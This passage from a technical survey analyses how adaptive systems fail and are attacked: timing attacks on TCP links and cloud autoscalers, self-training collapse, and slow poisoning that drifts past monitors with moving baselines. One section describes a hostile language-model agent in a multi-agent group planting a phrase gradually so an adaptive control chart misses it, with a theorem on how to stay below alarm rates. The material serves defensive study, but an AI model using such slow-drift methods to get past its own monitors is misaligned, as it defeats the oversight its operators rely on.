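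A dead zone can stop that drift. The retuner ignores any error below a set size, so small disturbances no longer push the gain upward. To choose that size, the designer has to know how large harmless disturbances can become. The drift continues if the dead zone is too narrow, but real errors go uncorrected if it is too wide. For example, a spam filter that ignores threshold errors of up to 0.01 may keep its threshold at 0.87 indefinitely when 0.86 would be better.

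Bounds on the parameters limit how far a bad adjustment can go. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses a method called projection to keep an adaptive parameter within a set boundary. The paper derives robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems in which the controller can measure every internal state, which isn't possible in many real systems. Bounds also prevent the system from following a real change beyond the permitted range, and they don't stop oscillation within it. With bounds of 0.80 and 0.95, the spam threshold in the three-day example would still swing from too strict to too loose.

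Hysteresis can help keep a retuner from switching back and forth between distinct settings, because it switches up at one level and back down only at a lower one. Suppose a cloud autoscaler adds a server when average load exceeds 70% and removes one when it falls below 70%. If demand equals the capacity of one and a half servers, two servers run at 75%, so the autoscaler adds a third. The load falls to 50%, so it removes the third server, and the cycle repeats although demand is constant. If it removes a server only when load falls below 40%, it stays at three.

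The gap between the two levels must be larger than the effect of one switch. Going from two servers to three reduces the load by a third, from 70% to about 47%, but going from one to two halves it to 35%. A lower limit of 40% would therefore still cause switching between one and two servers. With a wider gap, the system stays longer in a setting it no longer needs, which here means paying for idle servers.

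A cooldown is useful when feedback is late. If the spam retuner waits four days between changes, each correction uses labels collected after the previous change took effect. The delay then no longer causes overshooting, and g can stay at 0.5. The threshold moves to 0.88 on day 4, 0.87 on day 8 and 0.865 on day 12, which is faster than making small corrections every day. But the cooldown must be longer than the whole delay, and if conditions change suddenly just after an adjustment, the retuner can't respond until the cooldown ends. Anyone who learns the schedule can exploit that wait or try to provoke oscillation.

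Several of these remedies add settings that can also be wrong. For example, the X-15 engineers added a deep filter to keep the MH-96 from shaking the aircraft's structure, but the filter slowed the loop's response enough to cause another oscillation. They found an acceptable compromise only after lowering the whole range of permitted gains.

### Learning from the system's own answers

A learned system can go wrong without oscillating. When correct labels are scarce, a retuner may adapt the model to new data using the model's own predictions, which is called test-time adaptation when it happens during use. This can help when most predictions are right, but the model also learns from its mistakes as if they were correct, which makes it more likely to repeat them.

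Suppose a spam filter retrains every week on mail it has labelled itself. Each week it mislabels the tenth of its remaining catch that looks most like ordinary mail, and after retraining it lets that kind of message through. If it catches all spam at first, it catches 90% after one round, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. These numbers are illustrative, and a real filter's losses may be less regular. The filter's predictions agree with its training labels throughout, so a monitor that checks only this agreement would not detect the decline.

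*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) calls the end point of such a process collapse. A model has collapsed when its probability of predicting some categories has fallen to zero, although those categories still occur in the data. For example, a collapsed spam filter could label every message legitimate while spam kept arriving.

A short test can miss this. Earlier studies typically took a model through a series of conditions once, so a rise in errors could mean either that the later conditions were harder or that the model was getting worse. The 2023 paper repeats the same series many times and compares the errors on each pass. If a model makes more errors under the same conditions on the tenth pass than on the first, the adaptation is the likely cause.

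The most direct protection is a small, regular supply of labels from people, which the model's own errors can't affect. The retuner can also return to a saved model at intervals, though the system then loses whatever it has correctly learned since that save. A gate that tests each update should compare it with a fixed reference, such as the original model. If it compares each version only with the one before, many small losses can pass one at a time and add up.

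### When decisions shape the data

Retuning on correct labels can still leave errors in place if the system's decisions determine which labels it gets. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. If its model underestimates the risk of a group of applicants, the bank lends to them, sees the defaults and corrects the model. If the model overestimates the risk, the bank rejects the group and gets no evidence of its mistake, so the error can last indefinitely.

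Chance alone can then make such a system steadily stricter. Suppose the bank judges each group by its latest 50 loans and stops lending to any group in which more than 10% default. A group with a true default rate of 8% should qualify, but any set of 50 loans has about a 21% chance of including six or more defaults, enough to exclude the group. If the bank reviews a fresh set of loans every year, it has about a 90% chance of excluding the group within ten years. Every label is correct and the retuner follows its rule exactly, but after an exclusion the bank makes no new loans to the group that could reveal the mistake.

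Using more history would make these mistakes rarer but, as usual, would lengthen the detection delay. Another solution, a form of forced exploration, is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model rejects. The bank loses money on some of these loans but gains evidence it would not otherwise have.

The mail provider faces a milder version of the problem. Few users look through their spam folders for legitimate mail. If the retuner treats every message left there as confirmed spam, a filter that becomes too strict creates training data that appear to support its decisions. The monitor's rescue rate may not reveal the error, because users can only rescue the messages they notice. The provider can check by having staff label a random sample of messages from inboxes and spam folders, but this takes time and requires access to private mail.

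## Attacks on the timing of adaptation

Whenever a system changes, it goes through a transition in which its settings don't fit its conditions. A cloud service hit by sudden load is slow until new servers start, and a retrained spam filter may make extra mistakes until it settles. These periods are normally short and rare, so designers tend to judge a system by how it runs once it has settled. But an attacker who keeps triggering changes can hold the system in transition much of the time. The attacker needs little traffic to do this, because most of the harm comes from the system's own reaction.

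The loops in the previous section became unstable because their feedback came late. A timing attack also works on a stable loop, because the attacker can wait for each disturbance to die away before causing the next.

### Damage per unit of effort

*Exploiting the Transients of Adaptation for RoQ Attacks on Internet Resources* (Guirguis, Bestavros and Matta, 2004) named these "reduction-of-quality" attacks and studied them on network links. Computers sending data with TCP, the internet's standard transmission protocol, adjust their speed to congestion. When a sender detects lost data, it typically halves its rate, then raises it again in small steps. This shares a link fairly among its users. But a burst that briefly fills the link makes many senders slow down at once, and they stay slow long after the burst ends.

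The team measured such attacks by their potency:

potency = damage / cost^(1/Ω)

Damage can be measured as the legitimate traffic lost, and cost as the attacker's own average traffic. Ω describes how aggressive the attacker is. At Ω = 1, potency is the legitimate traffic lost per unit of attack traffic. A larger Ω gives less weight to cost and suits an attacker who will flood the link however much traffic it takes.

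Their control model shows why slow adaptation helps the attacker. Each sender changes its rate x according to

rate of change of x = κ × (w − x × p)

Here κ is the speed of reaction, w is a constant upward push, and p is a congestion signal that rises steeply as the link fills. The rate x settles where x × p equals w. A burst raises p, so x moves towards a lower resting point, then climbs back when the burst ends. If the system settles at speed λ′ during the burst and λ afterwards, the two transitions take about 1/λ′ + 1/λ in total. For illustration, the team set damage equal to the burst's rate multiplied by this time, and cost equal to the rate divided by this time, because slower transitions let the attacker wait longer between bursts. At Ω = 1, potency is then the square of the transition time, so a system that takes twice as long to settle suffers four times the damage per unit of cost.

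In a simulation, 19 ordinary senders shared a link that could carry 2,000 packets a second. The attacker filled the link for a fifth of a second every five seconds. Legitimate traffic fell by 475 packets a second, nearly a quarter of the link's capacity, while the attacker's traffic averaged 44 packets a second. The attack's potency, the ratio of legitimate traffic lost to attack traffic, was therefore more than 10. With RED, a scheme that signals congestion before the queue is full, the potency was 8.3. The attacker's average traffic was no higher than an ordinary sender's, so a monitor that looked for unusually heavy users would not have found it.

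The team then attacked real connections that passed through a router in their laboratory. The traffic figures below are in megabits per second.

| Attack | Legitimate traffic before | During the attack | Attack traffic | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed bursts, local server | 8.45 | 4.47 | 0.45 | 8.8 |
| Timed bursts, transatlantic server | 8.08 | 3.60 | 0.37 | 12.1 |
| "Shrew" attack, transatlantic server | 8.08 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 4.3 |

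The shrew attack, described in 2003, uses longer bursts to keep TCP senders in the long pause they make after heavy losses. It did more total damage but needed about four times as much traffic. A continuous flood would have stopped almost everything, but with a potency near zero. The tests involved only six connections, and the team reported the best of the many timings it tried. The results show that the effect is real, but a busy link with thousands of senders might behave differently.

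### A server that turns away its own users

A follow-up by Guirguis, Bestavros and colleagues (2005), *Reduction of Quality (RoQ) Attacks on Internet End-Systems*, is closer to the two-layer design. A web server is the base system, a monitor measures how busy it is, and a controller adjusts the share of requests it admits:

new share = old share + K × (target − utilisation)

Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a slight overload and an enormous backlog produce the same signal. In both cases the controller lowers the share by only K × (1 − target) at each step. An overloaded server also works more slowly because it spends time moving data in and out of memory. A single burst therefore leaves a backlog that takes a long time to clear, while the controller turns away legitimate users. Once the server has recovered, the attacker sends another burst.

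In the mathematical model, each attack request led to more than 100 rejections of legitimate requests. On a real server in the laboratory, a burst of 800 requests caused several minutes of disruption and about 8 rejections per attack request. The team treats 8 as a lower bound because they had to keep the load moderate to prevent the operating system from killing tasks. But deployed servers may also kill tasks under severe overload, so the figure of 100 best describes a server that does not.

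Late measurements made the attack stronger. When the controller used measurements about 60 seconds old, each attack request caused more than 18 rejections. A higher K reduced the damage but also makes the controller overreact to small changes in normal use. A designer who tunes K only for normal use may therefore make the server easier to attack.

The server could also queue excess requests instead of rejecting them. This works if the average load, including the attack, stays within the server's capacity and users can tolerate the wait. In an online auction or a game, the wait could be the harm the attacker wanted.

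### The Yo-Yo attack on cloud autoscaling

Cloud providers recommend autoscaling as a defence against floods of fake traffic. During a steady flood, the autoscaler adds servers until each one carries a normal load again. The owner pays for the extra servers, but users notice little after the first few minutes.

*DDoS and Cloud Auto-Scaling Mechanism* (Cohen Gadol, 2016) analyses the Yo-Yo attack, which alternates between bursts of traffic and pauses. During each burst, users wait while the autoscaler starts new servers. When the servers are ready, the attacker stops, and the owner pays for idle machines until the autoscaler removes them. The attacker then begins the next burst.

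In her example, a site normally runs ten servers and the attack triples its traffic. The autoscaler waits one minute before it reacts, and a new server takes two more minutes to start. Removing servers takes just as long. The table compares a steady flood with the Yo-Yo attack under two scaling policies.

| | Steady flood | Yo-Yo, all servers added at once | Yo-Yo, servers added one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
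| Attack traffic relative to the flood | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Average extra servers | 200% | 167% | 100% |
| Average extra load per server | about 0% | 100% | about 30% |

Adding all the servers at once handles the load in three minutes instead of an hour, but it also lets the attacker complete a full cycle every six minutes. The slower policy does less harm under attack but more during a real surge in demand. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows when each phase ends. Cohen Gadol argues that an attacker can estimate this from the site's response times. In her test on Amazon's cloud, server numbers and response times followed the predicted pattern, and some errors continued after the bursts stopped.

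Such after-effects occur partly because programs often resend failed requests. *RetryGuard* (2025) warns that these retries can turn a burst of a few seconds into minutes of extra traffic and cost.

Newer cloud services often run on Kubernetes, which packs small units of software called pods onto virtual machines. Pods start in less than 30 seconds, which could make Kubernetes more resistant to the attack. Ben David and Bremler-Barr (2021), in *Kubernetes Autoscaling*, tested this on Google's cloud with fake traffic at twenty times the normal rate, in ten-minute bursts separated by twenty-minute pauses. The number of pods rose from 4 to 120. They soon filled the existing machines, so Kubernetes also had to increase the number of machines from 4 to 32, and new machines took about two minutes to start.

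| | Steady flood, Kubernetes | Yo-Yo, Kubernetes | Yo-Yo, virtual machines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack traffic, as a multiple of normal traffic | 20 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Extra machines, as a multiple of the normal number | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Extra response time, as a multiple of the normal time | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.66 |

With a third of the traffic, the Yo-Yo attack on Kubernetes added about 70% as much cost as the flood and about 50% more delay. Kubernetes slowed down less than the virtual machines, but its extra cost was about the same. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team limited the virtual-machine system to 24 machines, which may have lowered its cost and increased its delay. The flood's average delay also depends on how long the test lasts, since nearly all of that delay occurs at the start.

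Ben David and Bremler-Barr also trained a detector on response times, processor load and the numbers of pods and machines, using XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The detector caught every attack in the test data, and 89% of its alarms were correct. But the team had recorded only 21 attacks and kept 30% of the recordings for testing, so the test included only about six attacks. The attacks had at least fifteen times the normal traffic, while the legitimate loads had at most seven times the base rate, so the test doesn't show how the detector handles weaker attacks. The detector also needs at least three complete attack cycles. If each cycle lasted half an hour, the owner would suffer 90 minutes of damage before the first alarm.

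### Rule-based and learned autoscalers

The autoscalers in these attacks followed fixed rules and did not learn from earlier bursts. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) reports that this is still typical. Google's Autopilot includes a learned recommender, but reinforcement learning has made no noticeable impact in production.

In simulation, a reinforcement-learning autoscaler seemed to beat a simple threshold rule by 965 cost units when its measurements arrived ten seconds late, because the rule swung between the minimum and maximum number of servers. Its advantage fell to 23 units against a controller modelled on the Kubernetes standard. That controller ignores deviations of up to 10% and waits five minutes before it removes servers. Removing the wait did not bring back the huge losses, so the wait alone can't explain the controller's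 stability.

They also falsified the learned autoscaler's observations. This changed its decisions on 21% of steps but increased its disadvantage against the standard controller only from 32 to 37 cost units. The standard controller did not receive the falsified data, and the test didn't alternate the load, so it provides little evidence about a Yo-Yo attack.

Other recent attacks on learned controllers also target data rather than timing. In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026), an attacker jams radio transmissions to corrupt the reward of a system that divides mobile network capacity. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Fog Computing Resource Provisioning Through Proactive Hardening* (2026) considers an attacker who manipulates a workload classifier and its training. How a learned autoscaler would respond to a Yo-Yo attack is therefore still unknown. The autoscaler might learn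 to expect the next burst and keep its servers running, which would prevent the slowdown but increase the cost.

Attackers can also exploit a learned defence by deliberately triggering its response. *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (2026) describes a program that diverts attack traffic to decoy pods. If attacks exceed 10% of traffic over five minutes, it also limits the service to one pod. The diversion worked in the reported test. If it failed, an attacker might keep the service at minimum capacity just by holding attacks above 10% of traffic. The test did not include such an attack, so this risk is inferred from the rule.

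### Provoked false alarms

A model that retrains after alarms should have the same weakness, since an attacker can fake the inputs or reports that set off an alarm. The size of the harm is inferred from how the parts behave separately. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) notes that research on attacking drift detectors is sparse. Hinder and colleagues studied the opposite problem, changes that escape detection.

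An attacker who could provoke an alarm in every batch would make the system retrain on every batch, so alarm-triggered retraining would no longer save computation as it did in the malware experiments.

An attacker who provokes alarms can also make the system discard a good model. The grid learner's simple monitor threw out a nearly correct policy after three unexpected rewards, even with no attacker involved. Anyone able to fake those rewards could have caused the same loss repeatedly. A gate can keep a worse model from taking effect, but only after the system has spent resources on retraining and testing.

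The people who review alarms also have limited time. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day periods of monitoring with five common detectors and no attacker. One detector, PSI, which compares how data are spread across set ranges, raised frequent false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 records. The paper warns that engineers who get too many alarms begin to ignore them or switch them off. An attacker could try to cause this, then start the real attack once nobody is checking. Stricter detectors raised fewer false alarms in the simulation but were often less sensitive.

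### What a cooldown costs under attack

A cooldown limits how often an attacker can trigger a change, at the price of slower responses to real ones.

Suppose that, as in the earlier spam example, an attacker needs three days and 300 fake reports to set off an alarm, and that each alarm leads to retraining. Each retraining causes 2,000 messages to be misfiled before the new model settles. For twelve weeks, the attacker triggers retraining as often as the cooldown allows. Spammers also change their wording once in that period, immediately after a retraining, and 1,120 extra pieces of spam get through each day until the next retraining. These numbers are illustrative.

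| Cooldown | Retrainings in 12 weeks | Messages misfiled by retraining | Extra spam while the real change waits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (3 days to raise an alarm) | 28 | 56,000 | 3,360 | 59,360 |
| 1 week | 12 | 24,000 | 7,840 | 31,840 |
| 2 weeks | 6 | 12,000 | 15,680 | 27,680 |
| 4 weeks | 3 | 6,000 | 31,360 | 37,360 |

The best cooldown in this example is about twelve days. In general, if an attack lasts N days, each change does harm h, and a real change does harm r per day while it waits, the total for a cooldown of c days is

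N × h / c + r × c

This is smallest when c = √(N × h / r). With more than one real change, r × c grows in proportion to the number of changes, and the best cooldown becomes shorter. A provider could estimate h and r from past incidents, but it can't know how long an attack will last.

Without an attacker, a cooldown does little harm when changes are rare, because it has usually ended before the next real change. Under attack, a cooldown is almost always running, so a real change will usually arrive during one. The attacker can also provoke one retraining and then begin a real spam campaign during the cooldown that follows. A cooldown caps the total harm from provoked changes, and a longer one reduces the number of retrainings, but each retraining still misfiles about seven messages for every fake report.

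A designer can reduce the harm done by a delay by delaying only one kind of change. Cohen Gadol recommends that autoscalers add servers quickly and remove them slowly. Users then suffer fewer slowdowns, but the owner pays for more idle servers. She also describes an attacker who exploits this by sending brief bursts of traffic, so that the extra servers are never idle long enough to be removed. In her example, the bursts cost the owner as much as a steady flood but use half the attack traffic. A cap on the number of servers limits the bill, but a real surge could then overload the site. A similar rule for the spam filter might let it return immediately to a saved, tested model during the cooldown but make new retraining wait.

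Another approach is to limit how much influence each source of traffic has, which leaves the system free to respond quickly. *GateDrain* (2026) tested such limits on a service that sends uncertain cases from a local model to a larger one in the cloud. The attacker altered inputs so that more of them went to the cloud. In some tests the attacker switched the attack on and off in five-second cycles, and in others spread it over as many as 2,500 identities. Neither tactic broke the overall limit, and 99% of requests from verified users finished within 90 milliseconds. However, attack traffic still took up to 59% of the cloud work, and the limits rejected some legitimate users who had not verified their identity.

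## Slow manipulation that the monitor accepts as normal

Provoking alarms may eventually lead someone to investigate. An attacker can attract less attention by changing the monitored numbers so gradually that the monitor accepts the change as normal. Success depends on whether the monitor's baseline is fixed or continually updated.

A fixed baseline limits how far a slow attacker can shift the system, because small changes add up until they set off an alarm. Legitimate changes add up too. If the mail provider takes on a million new users who report spam more readily, the alarm sounds every day until an engineer resets the baseline. A baseline that updates itself adjusts to these new users, but it also adjusts to an attacker's changes if they come slowly enough.

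### How fast an attacker can move

Suppose the monitor compares each reading with the average of the last w readings and raises an alarm if they differ by more than k standard deviations. An attacker pushes the reading up by d standard deviations at every step. The last w readings then lie d, 2d and so on up to w × d below the current one, so their average is d × (w + 1)/2 below it. No alarm sounds as long as

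d ≤ 2k / (w + 1)

With w = 200 and k = 3, the reading can drift by about 0.03 standard deviations per step without triggering an alarm. At that rate, it moves 24 standard deviations in 800 steps. A monitor with a fixed baseline and the same k would raise an alarm after about 100 steps.

This calculation ignores noise. Real readings vary by chance, and an attacker who moves at the full limit keeps the typical reading at the alarm threshold, so about half the readings exceed it. A cautious attacker therefore moves more slowly. At a tenth of the limit, about 0.4% of readings set off an alarm, compared with 0.27% without an attack (assuming normally distributed noise). Moving the same 24 standard deviations then takes 8,000 steps, but the extra alarms are hard to notice.

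The calculation also assumes a known, constant value for the usual spread of the readings. If the monitor instead estimates the spread from the same 200 readings, the drift raises that estimate and widens the limits. Without noise, the fastest steady drift that goes undetected then rises from 0.03 to about 0.14 a step.

Thresholds set as a multiple of the baseline are riskier still, because the increase an attacker can make without raising an alarm grows with the baseline. The provider's monitor raises an alarm when reports reach twice the baseline for three days. If missed spam grows by 5% a day, the report rate never reaches twice its average over the previous thirty days, so it climbs from 1% of inbox messages to 4.3% after thirty days and almost 19% after sixty without an alarm. With the fixed baseline, the alarm would sound on day 17.

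### Early attacks on network monitors

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated gradual poisoning on data from Abilene, a backbone network with twelve main nodes. The monitor under attack looked for floods of traffic. It used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns in how traffic on different links rises and falls together, and flagged traffic that didn't fit them.

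The attacker planned to flood one route and prepared by sending irregular junk traffic along it. The monitor learned that traffic on this route normally varied a lot, so the later flood looked less unusual. Without preparation, the monitor missed 4% of floods. After one week of junk that raised traffic on the route by an average of 10%, it missed 24%. A slower version called "Boiling Frog", in which the volume grew by 5% a week for three weeks, gave the flood a 50% chance of getting through.

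A follow-up paper, *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), explains why slow manipulation is hard to stop. Network traffic changes over time, so operators retrain the monitor regularly, for example every week. Before learning from the past week's traffic, the monitor removes anything it flagged, but it doesn't flag small increases, so they become part of the next baseline.

The team's defence replaced the variance, which a few extreme values can inflate, with a measure of spread based on medians, and changed the alarm threshold. They report that poisoning had little effect on the new detector, which did about as well as the original on clean traffic. But a median resists corruption only while most of the data are untampered, so this defence depends on how much of the traffic the attacker supplies.

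*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how much that share matters. The monitor it studies averages its training data and accepts a new data point as normal if it lies within a set distance, the radius, of this average. An attacker who wants the monitor to accept a harmful point outside the radius does best to keep sending points just inside the edge nearest the harmful point, which drags the average towards it.

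If the attacker supplies all the new data, how fast the monitor's average moves depends on how much old data the monitor keeps. Let n be the number of points the monitor starts with, i the number of attack points and D the distance the average has moved, measured in radii. If the monitor uses a window that always holds n points, D = i/n. If it keeps every point, D is at most ln(1 + i/n), because each new point counts for less than the one before. For n = 1,000, the attacker needs the following numbers of points.

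| Distance moved | Window of 1,000 points | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,000 | about 1,700 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | about 6,400 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | about 147,000 |

Unlimited memory makes a long move extremely expensive for the attacker, but it also makes the monitor slower and slower to follow real change.

If the attacker supplies only a fraction ν of the data, the honest points pull the average back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν) × D, so on average the attacker gets no further than

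D = ν / (1 − ν)

even with unlimited time. At 10% of the data, the average moves by about a ninth of a radius and stops. Kloft and Laskov applied the formula to recorded web traffic and 20 kinds of attack on web servers, and found that an attacker would need between about 5.5% and 15% of the traffic, depending on the attack. They then simulated one attack for which the formula gave 15.2%. It succeeded when the attacker controlled 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%.

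This is a stronger protection than a long memory, but only where honest data are plentiful. A busy website may receive so much ordinary traffic that an attacker cannot supply 15% of the total. But in the earlier example, the attacker clicked "not spam" as often as honest users did, which makes ν one half and lets the average move by a full radius. The bound also assumes that the centre of the honest data does not drift.

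### Fixed and adaptive control charts

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares the two kinds of baseline directly. It studies groups of language-model agents, which are less narrow than the systems described so far. Five agents learned the answers to 50 questions by asking one another. The correct answers to ten of the questions kept changing, so the agents had to keep learning. At each step, the researchers condensed all the agents' answers into a single number and tracked it with a control chart.

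The fixed chart took its baseline from steps 100 to 300. As the agents kept learning, the monitored value drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated false alarms. The adaptive chart recalculated the average and spread from the last 200 steps, and the value mostly stayed within that chart's limits.

The team then had one agent turn hostile at step 400 and answer some questions with a planted phrase, with a probability that rose to 75%. When the rise took 10 steps, the adaptive chart raised several alarms in a row, and the other agents' accuracy fell sharply, then partly recovered. When the rise took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved along with the monitored number and it raised few alarms, while accuracy slowly fell and stayed low.

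To see how often this happens, the team ran 100 simulations of each of three cases: a group with no attacker, a fast attack that built up over 100 steps, and a slow attack that took 800. Running a language model hundreds of times was too expensive, so they used a simple program that looked up stored answers. When the program found the planted phrase in its records, it repeated it 80% of the time, about as often as the real model had. The fast attack caused a clear spike in alarms with limits set at 2, 3 or 5 standard deviations. The slow attack set off fewer alarms at every setting, and at 5 it was almost indistinguishable from no attack.

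The last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a chart with limits at 5 standard deviations rarely detects gradual changes. The team also calculated the number for each step using data from the complete run, including later steps, which a live monitor wouldn't have yet.

### What the theorem proves

Helm and colleagues explain the result with a property of adaptive charts. If the readings jump to a new level and stay there, then after w steps the window contains only readings from the new level. The chart is then comparing new readings with each other, so its chance of raising an alarm is the same as before the jump. It can therefore detect a lasting change only during those w steps.

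Their main theorem describes an attack based on this. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker needs 240 false answers to shift the system by the desired amount. Spreading them evenly over 800 steps puts 60 in each window of 200 steps, while spreading the same 240 over 8,000 steps puts only 6 in each. By spreading them over even more steps, the attacker can bring the chance of an alarm at any step as close as desired to the ordinary false alarm rate.

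The theorem assumes that the shift grows in proportion to the number of false answers up to some budget B, with each answer adding at least an amount C. It covers only shifts smaller than C × B/2. It also requires enough hostile agents for their random effects to average out. Under the formula, raising the attacker's certainty of success from 90% to 99% takes about 1.8 times as many agents, and a longer attack cannot make up for having too few.

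Helm and colleagues also assume that, without an attack, the readings vary independently around a constant average. They acknowledge that their own simulations violate this assumption, and a system with a constant average wouldn't need an adaptive baseline. They expect the result to hold under weaker conditions but haven't proved it. In the simple drift calculation, legitimate movement can help or hinder the attacker. With a limit of 0.03 a step, an attacker can push readings up by 0.05 a step if honest readings are falling by 0.02, but only by 0.01 if they are rising by 0.02.

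The team conjectures that no monitor can both accept all legitimate change and detect all attacks. This is very plausible for a monitor that has only the readings, because any rule must treat a slow attack and a legitimate change alike if they produce the same readings. The argument is much weaker for a monitor with other evidence, such as a sample of decisions that people have checked.

A more sophisticated statistical rule is still vulnerable if it relies on a recent baseline. CUSUM adds up small deviations, but if it measures them from a moving average, they shrink as the average shifts with the data. If it measures them from a fixed reference, it adds up legitimate drift as well. Helm and colleagues suggest running CUSUM alongside an ordinary control chart, since an attack timed to evade one might not evade the other.

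The absorbed jump and the drift arithmetic carry over to narrow systems because they depend only on comparing a number with its own recent average. The spam filter's report rate is such a number, and each fake click moves it by a predictable amount. The contamination results carry over less easily. In simulations with 100,000 agents, each in contact with about 1,000 others, 100 hostile agents got the planted phrase into the records of 57% of the honest agents without raising the alarm rate. That happened because honest agents repeated the phrase to each other. Mail users don't copy one another's clicks, so they would keep pulling the baseline back, as in Kloft and Laskov's formula.

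### A maintenance monitor that follows its attacker

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gives an example closer to a narrow system. A neural network estimates from sensor readings how many operating cycles an engine has left before it fails, and a language model uses the estimate to order maintenance. An attacker who can slightly alter the readings can make a healthy engine look worn out or a failing one look healthy.

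The ConfGuard monitor's baseline relies on the physical fact that an engine's remaining life can't rise and can fall by at most one cycle for each cycle that passes. The monitor takes the last 30 estimates it accepted for that engine, reduces each by the time that has passed, and uses the median as the expected value. It adjusts for new engines, whose estimates stay at the 125-cycle maximum. If a new estimate is too far from the expected value, the monitor sends the decision to a person and keeps the estimate out of its history.

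The team tested it on simulated data from 100 engines and compared it with a monitor that only checked whether estimates were within a fixed physical range. The attacker manipulated the sensors continuously from when the engine began to wear. The figures show how often the monitor raised an alarm before any harmful order, and how often the attacker could trigger an urgent maintenance order for a healthy engine.

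| Attack | Monitor | Engines with an alarm before any harm | Healthy readings that led to urgent maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same alteration every time | Fixed range | 0% | 100% |
| The same alteration every time | ConfGuard | 100% | 14.2% |
| Adapted to each reading, not hidden | Fixed range | 0% | 100% |
| Adapted to each reading, not hidden | ConfGuard | 100% | 13.8% |
| Adapted and kept within the monitor's limits | Fixed range | 0% | 100% |
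| Adapted and kept within the monitor's limits | ConfGuard | 0% | 63.8% |

ConfGuard caught every open attack before the attack did harm, but it never caught the covert attacker in time. Each altered estimate it accepted entered its history and lowered the expected value for the next one. A median protects the history from a single bad entry, but this attacker eventually supplied most of the entries. Shorter histories were easier to shift. With only the last five estimates, the attacker succeeded on 86.8% of healthy readings.

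Stricter limits helped only a little. In the five-estimate version, lowering the permitted drop below the expected value from 18.2 to 10.8 cycles cut the attacker's success rate from 86.8% to 77.5%, but it raised the share of legitimate decisions sent to a person from 3.0% to 16.5%. At an assumed $45 per review, the added cost rose from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision.

These success rates are upper bounds because the covert attacker is idealised. It knows the monitor's limits, chooses a new target for every reading and can place the estimate anywhere the permitted sensor changes could move it. A real attacker would have to find the right changes for each reading and keep control of the sensors throughout.

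The attack is also less effective in the more dangerous direction, which is making a failing engine look healthy. The covert attacker managed this on 22.1% of the relevant readings, and the rate was the same with any of the monitors or with none. The attack was weaker here because the neural network was much easier to push towards predicting failure than away from it, so the figure is little evidence of how well the monitors work. Another network might not have this bias.

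ConfGuard still improves on the fixed range against a covert attacker who alters only one reading. Such an attacker could get urgent maintenance ordered on 4.6% of healthy readings, compared with 52.9% under the fixed range. An attacker therefore has to manipulate several readings, which produces a run of estimates that all move in the same direction. The team suggests treating such a run as a warning sign.

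### What the defences cost in adaptivity

The provider can keep the 200-step baseline for sudden changes and add a second, slower one that averages over 2,000 steps. The table applies the earlier drift formula with k = 3, no noise and constant spread. The last column shows how long the alarm would continue after a legitimate, permanent jump of 6 standard deviations.

| Baseline | Fastest drift without an alarm | Steps to move 24 standard deviations | Alarm after a legitimate jump |
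|---|---|---|---|
| Last 200 steps | 0.03 a step | about 800 | 100 steps |
| Last 2,000 steps | 0.003 a step | about 8,000 | 1,000 steps |
| Fixed | none in the long run | alarm after about 100 | until someone resets it |

The slower baseline makes the attack take ten times as long but doesn't prevent it. It also raises an alarm at any legitimate trend faster than 0.003 a step, and takes ten times as long to accept a legitimate jump. Kloft and Laskov recommend a large window as a practical compromise, but they didn't test a fast and a slow baseline together. The combination is most useful if attackers have little time, as with a spammer whose accounts soon get closed.

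Another option is to tie the baseline to data the attacker can't alter. Arunkumar and colleagues tested a limited version, in which ConfGuard updated its reference only at inspections. With an inspection every 25 cycles, the covert attacker's success rate fell to 48.0%, from 63.8% with the original moving history, and the monitor sent only 2.7% of legitimate decisions to a person. With an inspection every 50 cycles, the attacker's success rate was 65.5%, slightly higher than with the moving history. By then the reference no longer matched the engine's condition, and the range of acceptable estimates had widened. Trusted data therefore have to be kept fresh, which takes someone's time.

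The trusted period also needs protection. Helm and colleagues point out that an attacker already active while the monitor collects its reference data can influence every later comparison.

For the mail provider, trusted data could be a daily sample of messages that staff check by hand, since fake accounts can't change those labels. But if the monitor compares each day's sample with a moving average of earlier samples, a gradual rise in missed spam still becomes normal. The provider also needs a fixed limit, such as an alarm whenever staff find that more than 2% of inbox messages are spam. A fixed limit causes fewer false alarms here than it would for message wording or report rates, because those can change for good reasons, while a rise in missed spam is a problem whatever its cause. The provider can therefore let baselines for inputs adapt and keep the limit on errors fixed. However, checking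 mail by hand takes staff time, and the limit catches only the kinds of harm that staff can recognise.

The monitor can also cap total drift by letting its baseline move freely only within a set distance of the last approved value. Suppose the cap is 6 standard deviations and the alarm sounds when the reading is more than 3 from the baseline. An attacker who shifts the reading by 0.03 per step pushes the baseline to the cap after about 300 steps. The reading has then moved by 9, and the next step sets off the alarm. A fixed baseline would have triggered it at 3, so the cap allows moderate legitimate change but gives the attacker three times as much room. Larger changes have to wait for someone to approve a new starting point. If that person looks only at recent data, the manipulated level may seem normal, and approving it would give the attacker another 6.

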